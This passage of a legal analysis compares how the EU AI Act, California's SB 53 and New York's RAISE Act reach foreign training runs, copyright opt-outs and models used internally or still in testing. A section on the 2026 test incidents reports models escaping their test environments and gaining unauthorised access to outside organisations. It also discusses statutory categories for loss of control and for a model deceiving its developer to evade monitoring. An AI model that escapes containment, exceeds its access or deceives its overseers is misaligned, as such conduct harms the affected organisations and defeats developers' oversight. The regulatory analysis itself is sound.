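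Companies keep their launch plans private, so the Commission will often be unable to tell the first case from the second. A company accused of late notice can claim that it only decided to launch in August. Board papers or early contracts with German customers could disprove that, but the Commission would have to obtain them. The Commission will therefore mostly enforce the early duties after a company has launched, and will depend on companies to volunteer information about foreign training runs that are still going on.

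### What a late decision to sell in Europe can't repair

A company that decides late to sell in the EU can still fulfil some of the duties it missed. Documentation is the easiest. If the company kept its logs, it can write the technical file in August and describe what happened in April. It can also evaluate the finished model for dangerous abilities, though it can no longer use the results to change how it ran the training. If the weights were poorly protected in May and someone stole a copy, improving security in August won't recover it.

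Training data is the worst problem. Developers usually collect their text before pre-training starts, so they may make the important decisions about copyright several months before the start of the "lifecycle" in which the European Commission expects them to apply their copyright policy. If the company's crawlers finished in January, a policy adopted on 1 April can't change what they collected. To remove material that the policy would have excluded, the company could filter the data set and train again, which at the pace in the example would occupy 25,000 chips for another ninety days, or 54 million chip-hours. The Commission's relief from retraining is for models that were on the market before August 2025.

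### A copyright duty for copying done abroad

Training a language model involves copying. A crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) downloads pages, and the developer stores them and copies them again while preparing the data. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, so the developer needs their permission or an exception in the law. In the EU, the relevant exception is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data by machine. Article 4(3) lets rightholders opt out, but for material on the web they must do so in a machine-readable way, for example in robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may fetch.

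Suppose a Munich newspaper has opted out in this way, but in January 2027 the Singapore company's crawler copied all the newspaper's articles anyway, from a server in Singapore. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows anyone with lawful access to works, including commercial companies, to copy them for computational data analysis. Rightholders cannot opt out, so the company broke no law in Singapore by making the copies.

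According to recital 106 of the AI Act, this doesn't exempt the company from the copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c). Every provider that places a model on the Union market should comply with that duty, wherever the copying for training took place. The recital's stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the Union by applying lower copyright standards than the Union's. So if the company wants to sell the model in Germany, it should have honoured the newspaper's opt-out in Singapore.

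The first objection is that copyright is territorial, meaning that a country's law governs copying done in that country. Article 53 requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", but that law doesn't restrict what a crawler does in Singapore. A company that copies only there would satisfy such a policy even if it ignored every European opt-out, because the opt-out withdraws a copyright exception that the company never needed.

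Recital 106 is part of the AI Act's preamble, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble of an EU law has no binding legal force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. So if Article 53 doesn't cover copying abroad, the recital can't extend it.

The usual reply is that the Act sets a condition for selling in the Union, much as the EU's aviation measure set a condition for landing there, and doesn't declare the copying in Singapore unlawful. The company can avoid the condition by not selling there. A copyright claim belongs to the newspaper, which can ask a court for damages, whereas the duty in Article 53 is owed to a regulator. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching that duty, but the breach doesn't make the January copying an infringement of the newspaper's rights. The newspaper also lacks the special right to complain about model providers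 under Article 89, which, as the European Commission notes, belongs to downstream providers.

This answers the objection about territory fairly well. It also helps that a crawler that skips the newspaper complies with both legal systems, since Singapore permits the company to copy it but doesn't require it to. Still, the condition goes further than the EU's timber rules. Those require importers to check that the tree was felled legally where it grew, whereas Recital 106 applies the Union's standard to copying that was legal where it took place. And since a developer can't easily leave the newspaper out of the model for Europeans only, users in Jakarta get a model without it too.

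The reply does less to answer the objection about recitals, which depends on whether Article 53 is ambiguous. The article probably is, because it can be read in two ways. The policy must aim to comply with Union copyright law in general and also "to identify and comply with" reservations of rights under Article 4(3). On the broader reading, a company can comply with the newspaper's robots.txt file wherever its crawler runs, so the duty is already in the article and the recital only confirms how far it extends. On the narrower reading, a reservation under Article 4(3) has no effect where Article 4 doesn't apply, so there is nothing to comply with. Courts may use a recital to choose between two possible readings, and this one explicitly supports the broader reading. The Commission therefore has the stronger argument, although a company facing a fine could fairly say that the legislature should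 have put such an important rule in the article itself.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English case shows what happens when a rightholder has only ordinary copyright law to rely on. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, claiming that Stability had infringed its copyright by training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that by the trial Getty accepted it had no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom and abandoned the claim. That also ended a related claim about its database rights. Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment* reports that there was evidence Stability had used Getty's images, but the training had happened outside the country.

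Getty then relied on a part of copyright law that works rather like a market-based rule. English law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes the claim as hypothetical in form. Getty argued that producing the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, so importing them was unlawful.

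On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted Getty's argument that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule isn't confined to books and discs (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But it held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because the trained model doesn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only on trade marks, and only to a limited extent, because early versions of the model had produced images with something like its watermark.

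The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), and Hogan Lovells list the appeal as pending. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge also made clear that the court had not ruled on the training claim. The case is therefore not authority for the view that training on protected pictures is lawful in England. It shows that a rightholder who can't show that the training happened there may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful.

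Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act avoids both obstacles that defeated Getty's copyright claims. The Commission doesn't have to prove where the training took place or that the weights contain copies of anything. It has to show that the company supplied the model in the Union and either had no adequate copyright policy or didn't apply the one it had. However, the rightholder loses control of the case, since the Commission decides whether to bring it. Getty's case isn't a precedent for the AI Act, which doesn't apply in the United Kingdom.

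### What EU courts have decided so far

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of what a model contains. It ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of several German songs, and that the memorised lyrics inside the model were copies. If higher courts agree, the place of training would matter less even in ordinary copyright law, because a developer that trained in the Emirates and then put such a model on a server in Frankfurt would be making a copy in Germany. But the ruling applies only to works that a model has memorised, and memorisation would be hard to show for most of the 40 trillion tokens in the example.

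*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced articles from its news sites, including one about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice about both Gemini's answers and its training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

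Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. He finds nothing to suggest that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, and he finds that the press publishers' right in dispute protects only against online uses of an article, which do not include training. He still discusses training to assist the judges, including whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the Union. But he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical points are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will decide the case without ruling on training abroad.

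Szpunar concludes that training in general involves copying and that the text and data mining exception normally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits on this permission. Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Robots.txt is a suitable way to express an opt-out. Szpunar also suggests that rightholders use the training summary required by the AI Act to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. The Munich newspaper could use the Singapore company's summary this way, whatever a court might decide about the copying.

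Szpunar is firmer about the chatbot's answers. Gemini retrieves current web pages and uses them to write its replies, and he thinks EU law can regulate this use of press articles without breaching the principle of territoriality. A developer that trained its model abroad would therefore still have to respect press publishers' rights when its chatbot uses Hungarian news sites to answer people in Hungary.

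According to Cornelißen, the judges have begun deliberating but have set no date for a judgment. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* by Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urges the Court to be cautious. Even a broad judgment would interpret the copyright directives, under which the Hungarian publisher sued, and not Article 53 of the AI Act. The question of whether a provider crawling from Singapore must honour European opt-outs will probably reach the Court only after the Commission has fined a company for ignoring them and the company has challenged the fine.

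## Does EU law reach a model that is still being tested or used only inside the company?

In the example, the Singapore company finishes pre-training at the end of June 2027 and opens its service to German customers on 1 September. In July and August only its own staff can use the model. They may use it to write software, check contracts and help design the next model. The company hasn't yet supplied anything to anyone in the Union, so a market-based rule appears not to apply.

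A model can cause harm before it is released. A thief can copy its weights, and an *agent*, meaning a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, can get into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. This period can last for months. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that developers' best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A developer may also never release a model. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but no article of the AI Act expressly covers internal use of models.

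### What the Act leaves out

Articles 2 and 3 contain three exclusions for research and development (reprinted as amended in July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Recital 97 adds one for internal use.

- *Article 2(8)* excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not part of the exclusion.
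- *Article 2(6)* excludes systems and models that someone developed and put into service only for scientific research and development.
- *Article 3(63)* defines general-purpose AI models, and leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
- *Recital 97* exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", if these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

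The companies' best argument is that Article 2(1)(a) treats systems and models differently. An AI *system* comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and under Article 3(11) putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If the Singapore company builds a hiring tool and uses it only in its Munich office, it has put a system into service without selling anything. For *models*, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, although the legislature evidently knew how to cover a company's own use.

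### What brings internal use back in

Recital 97 partly closes the gap. It treats a provider's model as placed on the market when the provider sells a system built on it, such as a chatbot, or puts such a system into service without selling it. Putting into service includes own use, so an internal tool built on the model could be enough.

The next sentence of the recital contains the exemption for purely internal processes. Under the sentence after that, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in the text reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. One can read the three sentences to mean that building a model into an internal system places it on the market unless the use is purely internal, but that a model with systemic risk is covered even then. On this reading, the Singapore company's model, at nearly ten times the threshold, has been covered since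 July.

A court could adopt either that reading or a rival one, in which "always" rules out exemptions, such as the one for open-source releases, only for models already on the market. An earlier sentence in the same recital supports the rival reading, because it applies the duties "once" a provider has placed a model on the market. The rival reading also fits the sentence after the "always" sentence, which leaves out models used solely for research before release and makes no exception for systemic risk.

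In the last example in paragraph 53 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for a process that is "essential" to a product or service it offers others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. The example reverses the exemption in recital 97. The exemption says that no duties apply if the process is inessential, but this doesn't imply that duties apply if the process is essential, because the model must still be placed on the market. To show that it has been, the Commission needs the recital's sentence about a provider's own system, or something like it.

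The guidelines don't define "essential" either. Suppose the Singapore company already sells a smaller model in Germany and uses the new, unreleased one to check customers' requests for signs of misuse. If the service can't run safely without those checks, the process is probably essential, whereas summarising minutes for the board isn't. Writing the company's software falls somewhere between, because the company could go back to human programmers but that might take months. If the company uses the model to rank job applicants in Munich, the process affects people's rights, whether or not it is essential.

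Article 2(1)(c), the rule on output used in the Union, is the broadest of the provisions that point towards coverage because it doesn't require a sale. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with staff in Europe. But the rule covers only systems, and the relevant duties on training data, systemic risk and incidents apply to providers of models. Under this rule, the developer would have whatever duties the Act sets for its type of system. These would probably be light for a research assistant, though they could be heavy for a hiring tool.

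### Pistillo's argument, premise by premise

Pistillo doesn't treat the question as settled, and describes several ways to bring internal use under the Act. The one he finds most persuasive for models has five steps:

1. The models that leading developers use internally are mostly general-purpose models.
2. To be useful inside the company, such a model has to be part of an AI system.
3. A developer that gives its staff the system for their work puts the system into service.
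4. A provider that puts into service a system containing its own model has placed the model on the market.
5. The exclusions for research and testing don't apply.

Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the same argument from recital 97 in very similar words, so its page adds little independent support.

The claim about general-purpose models is hard to dispute for the relevant companies. Pistillo acknowledges exceptions, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins. His argument does not cover a developer that uses only specialised models internally.

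It is also hard to use a large model without a system. Under recital 97, adding a user interface to a model can be enough to make a system, and an agent that writes software also needs tools, permissions and access to the company's code. But a researcher can load the bare weights and measure how the network responds to a set of inputs without building a system. Pistillo accepts that a model used only in this way stays outside the Act until the developer builds it into a system or releases it.

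Under Article 3(11), the staff's use counts as putting a system into service only if the system is supplied for own use "for its intended purpose". The Act defines that purpose by what the provider has written in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Singapore company could argue that its internal assistant has no such documents and that its staff are only trying it out. Pistillo answers that if a developer means its staff to use a system, internal use is its intended purpose. That seems right if a thousand employees have used the tool every day for two months, but doubtful if only six engineers have used it since Monday.

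The fourth step is the weakest, because no article supports it. Pistillo relies on recital 97 and cites *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may cast light on the meaning of a legal rule but said it cannot itself be such a rule. Elsewhere in the commentary, Pistillo uses this principle to dismiss recital 109, which would excuse anyone who *uses* a model for scientific research, arguing that a recital can't depart from the articles. A company could make the same objection to his use of recital 97.

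So his argument needs an article that the recital can interpret. The candidate is the definition of making available, which covers supply for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". As an alternative argument, Pistillo reads those words broadly. The Commission's Blue Guide on product rules describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation includes goods for use in the trader's own business. If the AI Act means the same, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. He concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Act's wording also differs between the two definitions, with the one for systems referring to use "in the Union" and the one that covers models referring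 to use "on the Union market".

Pistillo also doesn't account for the exemption for purely internal processes, though he quotes it in a footnote. If the exemption applies, most ordinary internal tools are again not covered. To keep them covered, he would have to argue that the exemption is never available for models with systemic risk, and that reading is open to the objections above.

His last argument is that the opposite result would be absurd, because the Act would cover a weak internal system that contains a specialised model but not the far more capable general-purpose models whose risks worried the legislature most. This has some force, but the result is less absurd than it looks. If the Act covers the internal system, it does so whatever kind of model the system contains, and only the separate duties for the model would not apply. The Act is also a product law, and a legislature that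 regulates products may choose not to regulate what a manufacturer does internally.

### Does someone have to use the model inside the EU?

On Pistillo's preferred route, EU law does reach a model that is still being tested or used only inside the company, but the developer's own use must be "in the Union". He gives the example of a developer that opens an internal system to staff in its European offices. He says nobody yet knows how authorities will interpret "in the Union".

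If ten engineers in the Singapore company's Munich office use the new model in July, the company has a system in use in the Union, even though the weights are in the Emirates. If the company gives access only to staff in Singapore, the route fails at the third step. If the Singapore staff email a colleague in Munich a report that the model wrote, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the system, but the company still hasn't put the system into service in the Union, so the email doesn't bring the model under EU law.

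This makes the rule easy to avoid, because the company can keep its Munich engineers on the old model for two months and lose very little. A duty that arises because a developer's employees work in Munich also depends on where the developer has offices rather than on whom it sells to.

The European Commission's example about essential processes may reach further. The eight other examples in paragraph 53 all mention "the Union market", but this one doesn't. It is still best read as covering only services for customers in the Union, because paragraph 54 ties every example to the definitions in the Act. Those definitions rule out a literal reading, which would cover an unreleased model that staff in Singapore use to run a service for customers in Jakarta. On the narrower reading, the company has placed the unreleased model on the Union market if staff in Singapore use it to screen requests from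 German customers of the older model, even though nobody in Europe can use it and whether or not the company has the Munich office.

### Is research exempt?

Article 2(8) seems to give a company a strong defence while its model is still in testing, but Pistillo reads the exclusion as covering only the time before *any* deployment, public or internal. The exclusion ends when the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, including for its own use. On his reading, the Singapore company can experiment, train and test freely until it gives the system to its staff for ordinary work.

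This reading fits the text, but it is circular on whether internal use of a model is covered. Article 2(8) stops applying on the day of internal deployment if that deployment counts as placing the model on the market; otherwise, the exclusion continues until the public launch. The answer still depends on whether the treatment of the system carries over to the model. On either view, use by staff who work only outside the Union doesn't end the exclusion, since it isn't own use "in the Union".

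Recital 97 also excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, while Article 3(63) omits the word "sole". In July the Singapore company is testing its model and also using it to review contracts. The recital's exclusion does not cover this mixed use, but under the article the company could argue that a model used for research remains excluded even if the legal department uses it too. The article is the binding text, but it would be odd if a single experiment could exempt everything else the company does with the model.

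The exclusion in Article 2(6) is permanent, so developers have more to gain from it. They could argue that a model they use only to develop better models serves "scientific research and development". Pistillo argues that the exclusion applies only if the developer built the system or model specifically for science and science is its only purpose. A general-purpose model that is also used to answer customers fails both tests. He also points to the Act's *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the product is on the market or in service.

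Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception would be scientific research, while using a model to make a training run use its chips more efficiently would be product development.

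He names several obvious limits to the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work. A discovery made purely from curiosity can become the basis of next year's product. The "or" in Article 2(6), which excludes "AI systems or AI models", is also awkward, because a special research system built around an ordinary commercial model might be exempt even though the model isn't. Even so, a company that intends to use the research to sell better models will struggle to show that science was its *only* purpose.

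### The test incidents of 2026

The dispute took on practical importance in 2026. In May, models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

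*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce its risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act on the May incident. The report was required only if the reporting duty covers models still being tested, so the Commission has already taken a position on part of the question. The duty existed in May, although the Commission couldn't enforce it with fines until August.

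By September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

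Lawyers responded that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model still being tested, because the Act is product legislation based on placing products on the market and putting them into service. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has sufficient legal powers and mainly lacks political backing and resources. But the strongest power he listed, restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", doesn't settle Gori's question about models still being tested.

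On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

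Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission had asked whether the incidents affected organisations based in the EU. An affected EU organisation would help the Commission show a risk "at Union level", which the duties for models with systemic risk require, but it wouldn't show that the developer had placed the model on the market. If an agent gets into a server in Frankfurt without its developer's approval, the developer hasn't supplied a model to the server's owner, and certainly not in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(1)(c) doesn't help much either, because Recital 22 limits it to output intended for use in the Union, and the developer didn't intend the agent to escape.

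The Commission might instead invoke the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches real companies' computers is plainly no longer in a simulation. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A developer that planned a closed test and lost control of it wasn't running such a trial. The argument would be stronger against a developer that deliberately tested its agent on the open internet.

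### New models, new versions and released models

"Still in testing" can describe three quite different models, and the research exemption is much stronger for some than for others.

| What the developer was testing | Does Article 2(8) protect the test? | The Commission's case |
|---|---|---|
| A new model that it has never released | Yes, unless internal use has already placed the model on the market | Weak |
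| An unreleased version of a model it has released | Not if both versions are legally the same model | Fairly good |
| A model that is already on the Union market | No | Strong |

For a new model, the Commission has to overcome the plain words of Article 2(8). Its view of the lifecycle rests partly on recitals, which can't cancel an exclusion in an article. Article 55 gives it some support by requiring providers to assess risks that stem from a model's *development*. One way to reconcile the two articles is to leave the July test unregulated but require the Singapore company's risk assessment to cover it when the model launches in September. On this reading, if the agent escaped during the test and the company left this out of the assessment, it would break the law in September. If it never launched the model, it would have no assessment to make. The theory that Bloomberg's sources described,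 a failure of risk assessment during internal research, goes further because it would make the July test itself a breach.

Whether EU law reaches a new version of a released model depends on what counts as one model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model. On that view, a version the company is still fine-tuning has been on the market since its predecessor's release, so Article 2(8), which excludes testing "prior to" release, would no longer apply to it. A company could answer that nobody outside has received this version, so its testing is still "prior to" release, and that the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission's definition is also hard to apply when a developer merges the weights of two models from separate pre-training runs, one released and one not. The guidelines mention merging as one reason for defining a model broadly,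 but don't explain which lifecycle the merged model belongs to.

The exemption in Article 2(8) gives no real protection to a model that European customers can already use, because it covers only the time before the model's release. The duties to assess risks and report incidents concern the model, so they would still apply if the developer tested it with the safeguards switched off, or inside an agent that it never meant to sell, and argued that this *system* was never in service.

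News reports that the incidents happened "during testing" are compatible with all three. A single incident can involve several models, so the Commission might have a strong case about one and a weak case about another. It can request information to establish which models the companies were running and whether Europeans already had access to them.

Even if a released model escapes, its provider has not necessarily broken the AI Act. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. Gori raised a similar point about the EU's law on defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company need only say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Under the AI Act, the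 Commission would have to examine what the company did. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Commission start with the code of practice, in which both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. The Commission could check whether a company kept those promises, but only for models the Act covers.

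## Which developers do the California and New York laws cover?

The EU dispute over unreleased models arises because the AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The California and New York laws mostly avoid this dispute because they apply to whoever trains a very large model, and several of their duties concern models the developer hasn't released. The two statutes share nearly all their definitions, often word for word, but only New York's requires a connection to the state.

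### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) decides who has duties through four definitions:

- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, later training included.
- A *frontier developer* is a person that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
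- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Because intention counts, a laboratory that starts a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day. If it abandons the run at 8 × 10^25 and has trained no other model above the compute threshold, it stops being a frontier developer, because it hasn't used enough compute and no longer intends to.

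It is less clear whether a half-trained model is already a frontier model, since the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must report incidents that concern its "frontier models", so the laboratory could argue that it needn't report an incident that happens when training has reached only 6 × 10^25 operations. California could answer that the definition of a frontier developer refers to starting to train "a frontier model", so the legislature used the term for unfinished models too. California's reading seems better. This question doesn't arise for the law's employee protections, because they refer to a frontier developer's foundation models of any size.

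The revenue test counts the developer's revenue together with that of every company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares its owner. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue therefore counts as large if its parent earns $600 million from selling phones. The money needn't come from AI or from California. A company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

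### Does the developer need a link to California?

Neither these definitions nor the duties mention California. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a frontier model, and to *deploy* means to make the model available to a third party, wherever that party is. The closest thing to a territorial provision lets employees ask for an injunction in the county where the violation happened or where the person concerned lives or does business, but it only determines which Californian court hears the case.

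As worded, SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, regardless of where they are established, train the model or sell it. Suppose a company in Seoul trains a model in Korea with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it only to Korean banks. If the company lost control of the model and somebody in Busan died as a result, the wording would require the company to report the death to California's Office of Emergency Services.

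The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted the law to cover developers with no connection to California. A court could read the statute as requiring a connection even though the text doesn't state one, and the US Constitution limits how far a state may regulate conduct elsewhere. The connection could be an office in California, a customer there or a risk to people there, but the text gives little guidance on which to choose. A foreign developer with a few Californian customers should assume that the law applies to it, while one with no connection to the state has a strong argument that it doesn't.

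Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also finds no territorial limit in SB 53, and describes the law as "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders". The evidence for this description is Governor Newsom's signing message, in which he presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But offering other states a law to copy doesn't mean that California's law binds companies there.

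### New York's territorial link

The final RAISE Act repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and deployment. But section 1425 of the New York State Senate's text also requires a link to the state, which California's law does not. The Korean company is outside the Act as long as its model has no such link to New York. The section defines the link with three verbs, and each raises different questions.

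The word *developed* makes the Act's coverage depend partly on where a model is trained. A company that trains a model on machines in Buffalo is covered even if it sells only in Asia. The Act may also cover a model trained in Texas if engineers in Manhattan prepared the training data, because development "in part" in New York is enough.

The word *deployed* makes the Act apply based on where a model is sold. One customer in New York seems to be enough, because the Act has no equivalent of the EU's test of whether an online seller is targeting the market.

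The Act doesn't define *operating*, which makes it the hardest word to apply. A model on a server in Albany is operating in New York. It is less clear whether a model on a server in the Emirates is operating in New York when the developer's own staff in Manhattan send it questions.

Section 1425 also doesn't specify who must be operating the model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids use in New York, and a student in Rochester downloads and runs them anyway. The model is now operating in New York, so under the wording of section 1425 the developer has duties there, even though its licence forbade that use. A court might hesitate to accept this result. But section 1428, which requires large developers to file an ownership statement, covers only a developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. The legislature could have written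 section 1425 the same way, which helps the state's case for the wider reading.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act applies to developers that make their models available in New York. That is the most common case, but section 1425 also covers others. The law firm adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The Munich firm that builds a contract-review tool on the Singapore company's model would therefore have no duties under the Act, even if it sold the tool widely in New York.

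The Act exempts academic research by accredited universities, but only those "in New York state", so it would cover a Swiss university that trained a frontier model and released it in New York. SB 53 has no exemption for universities.

Until the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers have duties under California's law but not under New York's.

### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
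|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Training a frontier model, or starting to | Training a frontier model, or starting to |
| Compute | 10^23 as an indication; above 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue | No threshold | Above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Territorial link | Supply on the Union market | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York |
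| Release needed? | Generally yes, but internal use is disputed | No, except for the transparency report | No, except for the transparency report |

Under both state laws, using a model internally doesn't count as deploying it, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore wait to publish its transparency report until customers get access. The other duties apply even to a model that stays inside the company, though in New York the model must still have one of the three links to the state.

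### What covered developers must do

Both laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to do three things:

- Publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state.
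- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also publish, follow and review every year a *frontier AI framework* that describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Neither law requires particular tests, as Gluck notes, and neither requires a licence or state approval before release.

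Both statutes define *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

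Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Each developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must follow its framework, so it can't avoid the duty by assessing nothing, though it will have less to send if the framework is vague.

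California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose a company sees strong evidence of an incident on 1 March 2027 and confirms it on 10 March. Its New York report is due on 4 March. If "discovering" in California's law means confirming, its California report is due on 25 March. Both states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

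The deadlines apply only to four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are a theft of weights and a loss of control, which count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Gluck's chart also counts a loss of control that results in loss of property, but the enacted text doesn't. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

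SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt, California required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived the company in this way. An agent can escape a badly built test environment without deceiving anyone. California's law therefore clearly covers unreleased models, but may not require a report when one of them breaks into another company's computers. The EU's reporting duty is broader, but may not apply to such a model.

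Each law also imposes duties that the other does not. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. New York's Act has no such protections, but it requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the new office's costs.

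### How New York's law changed

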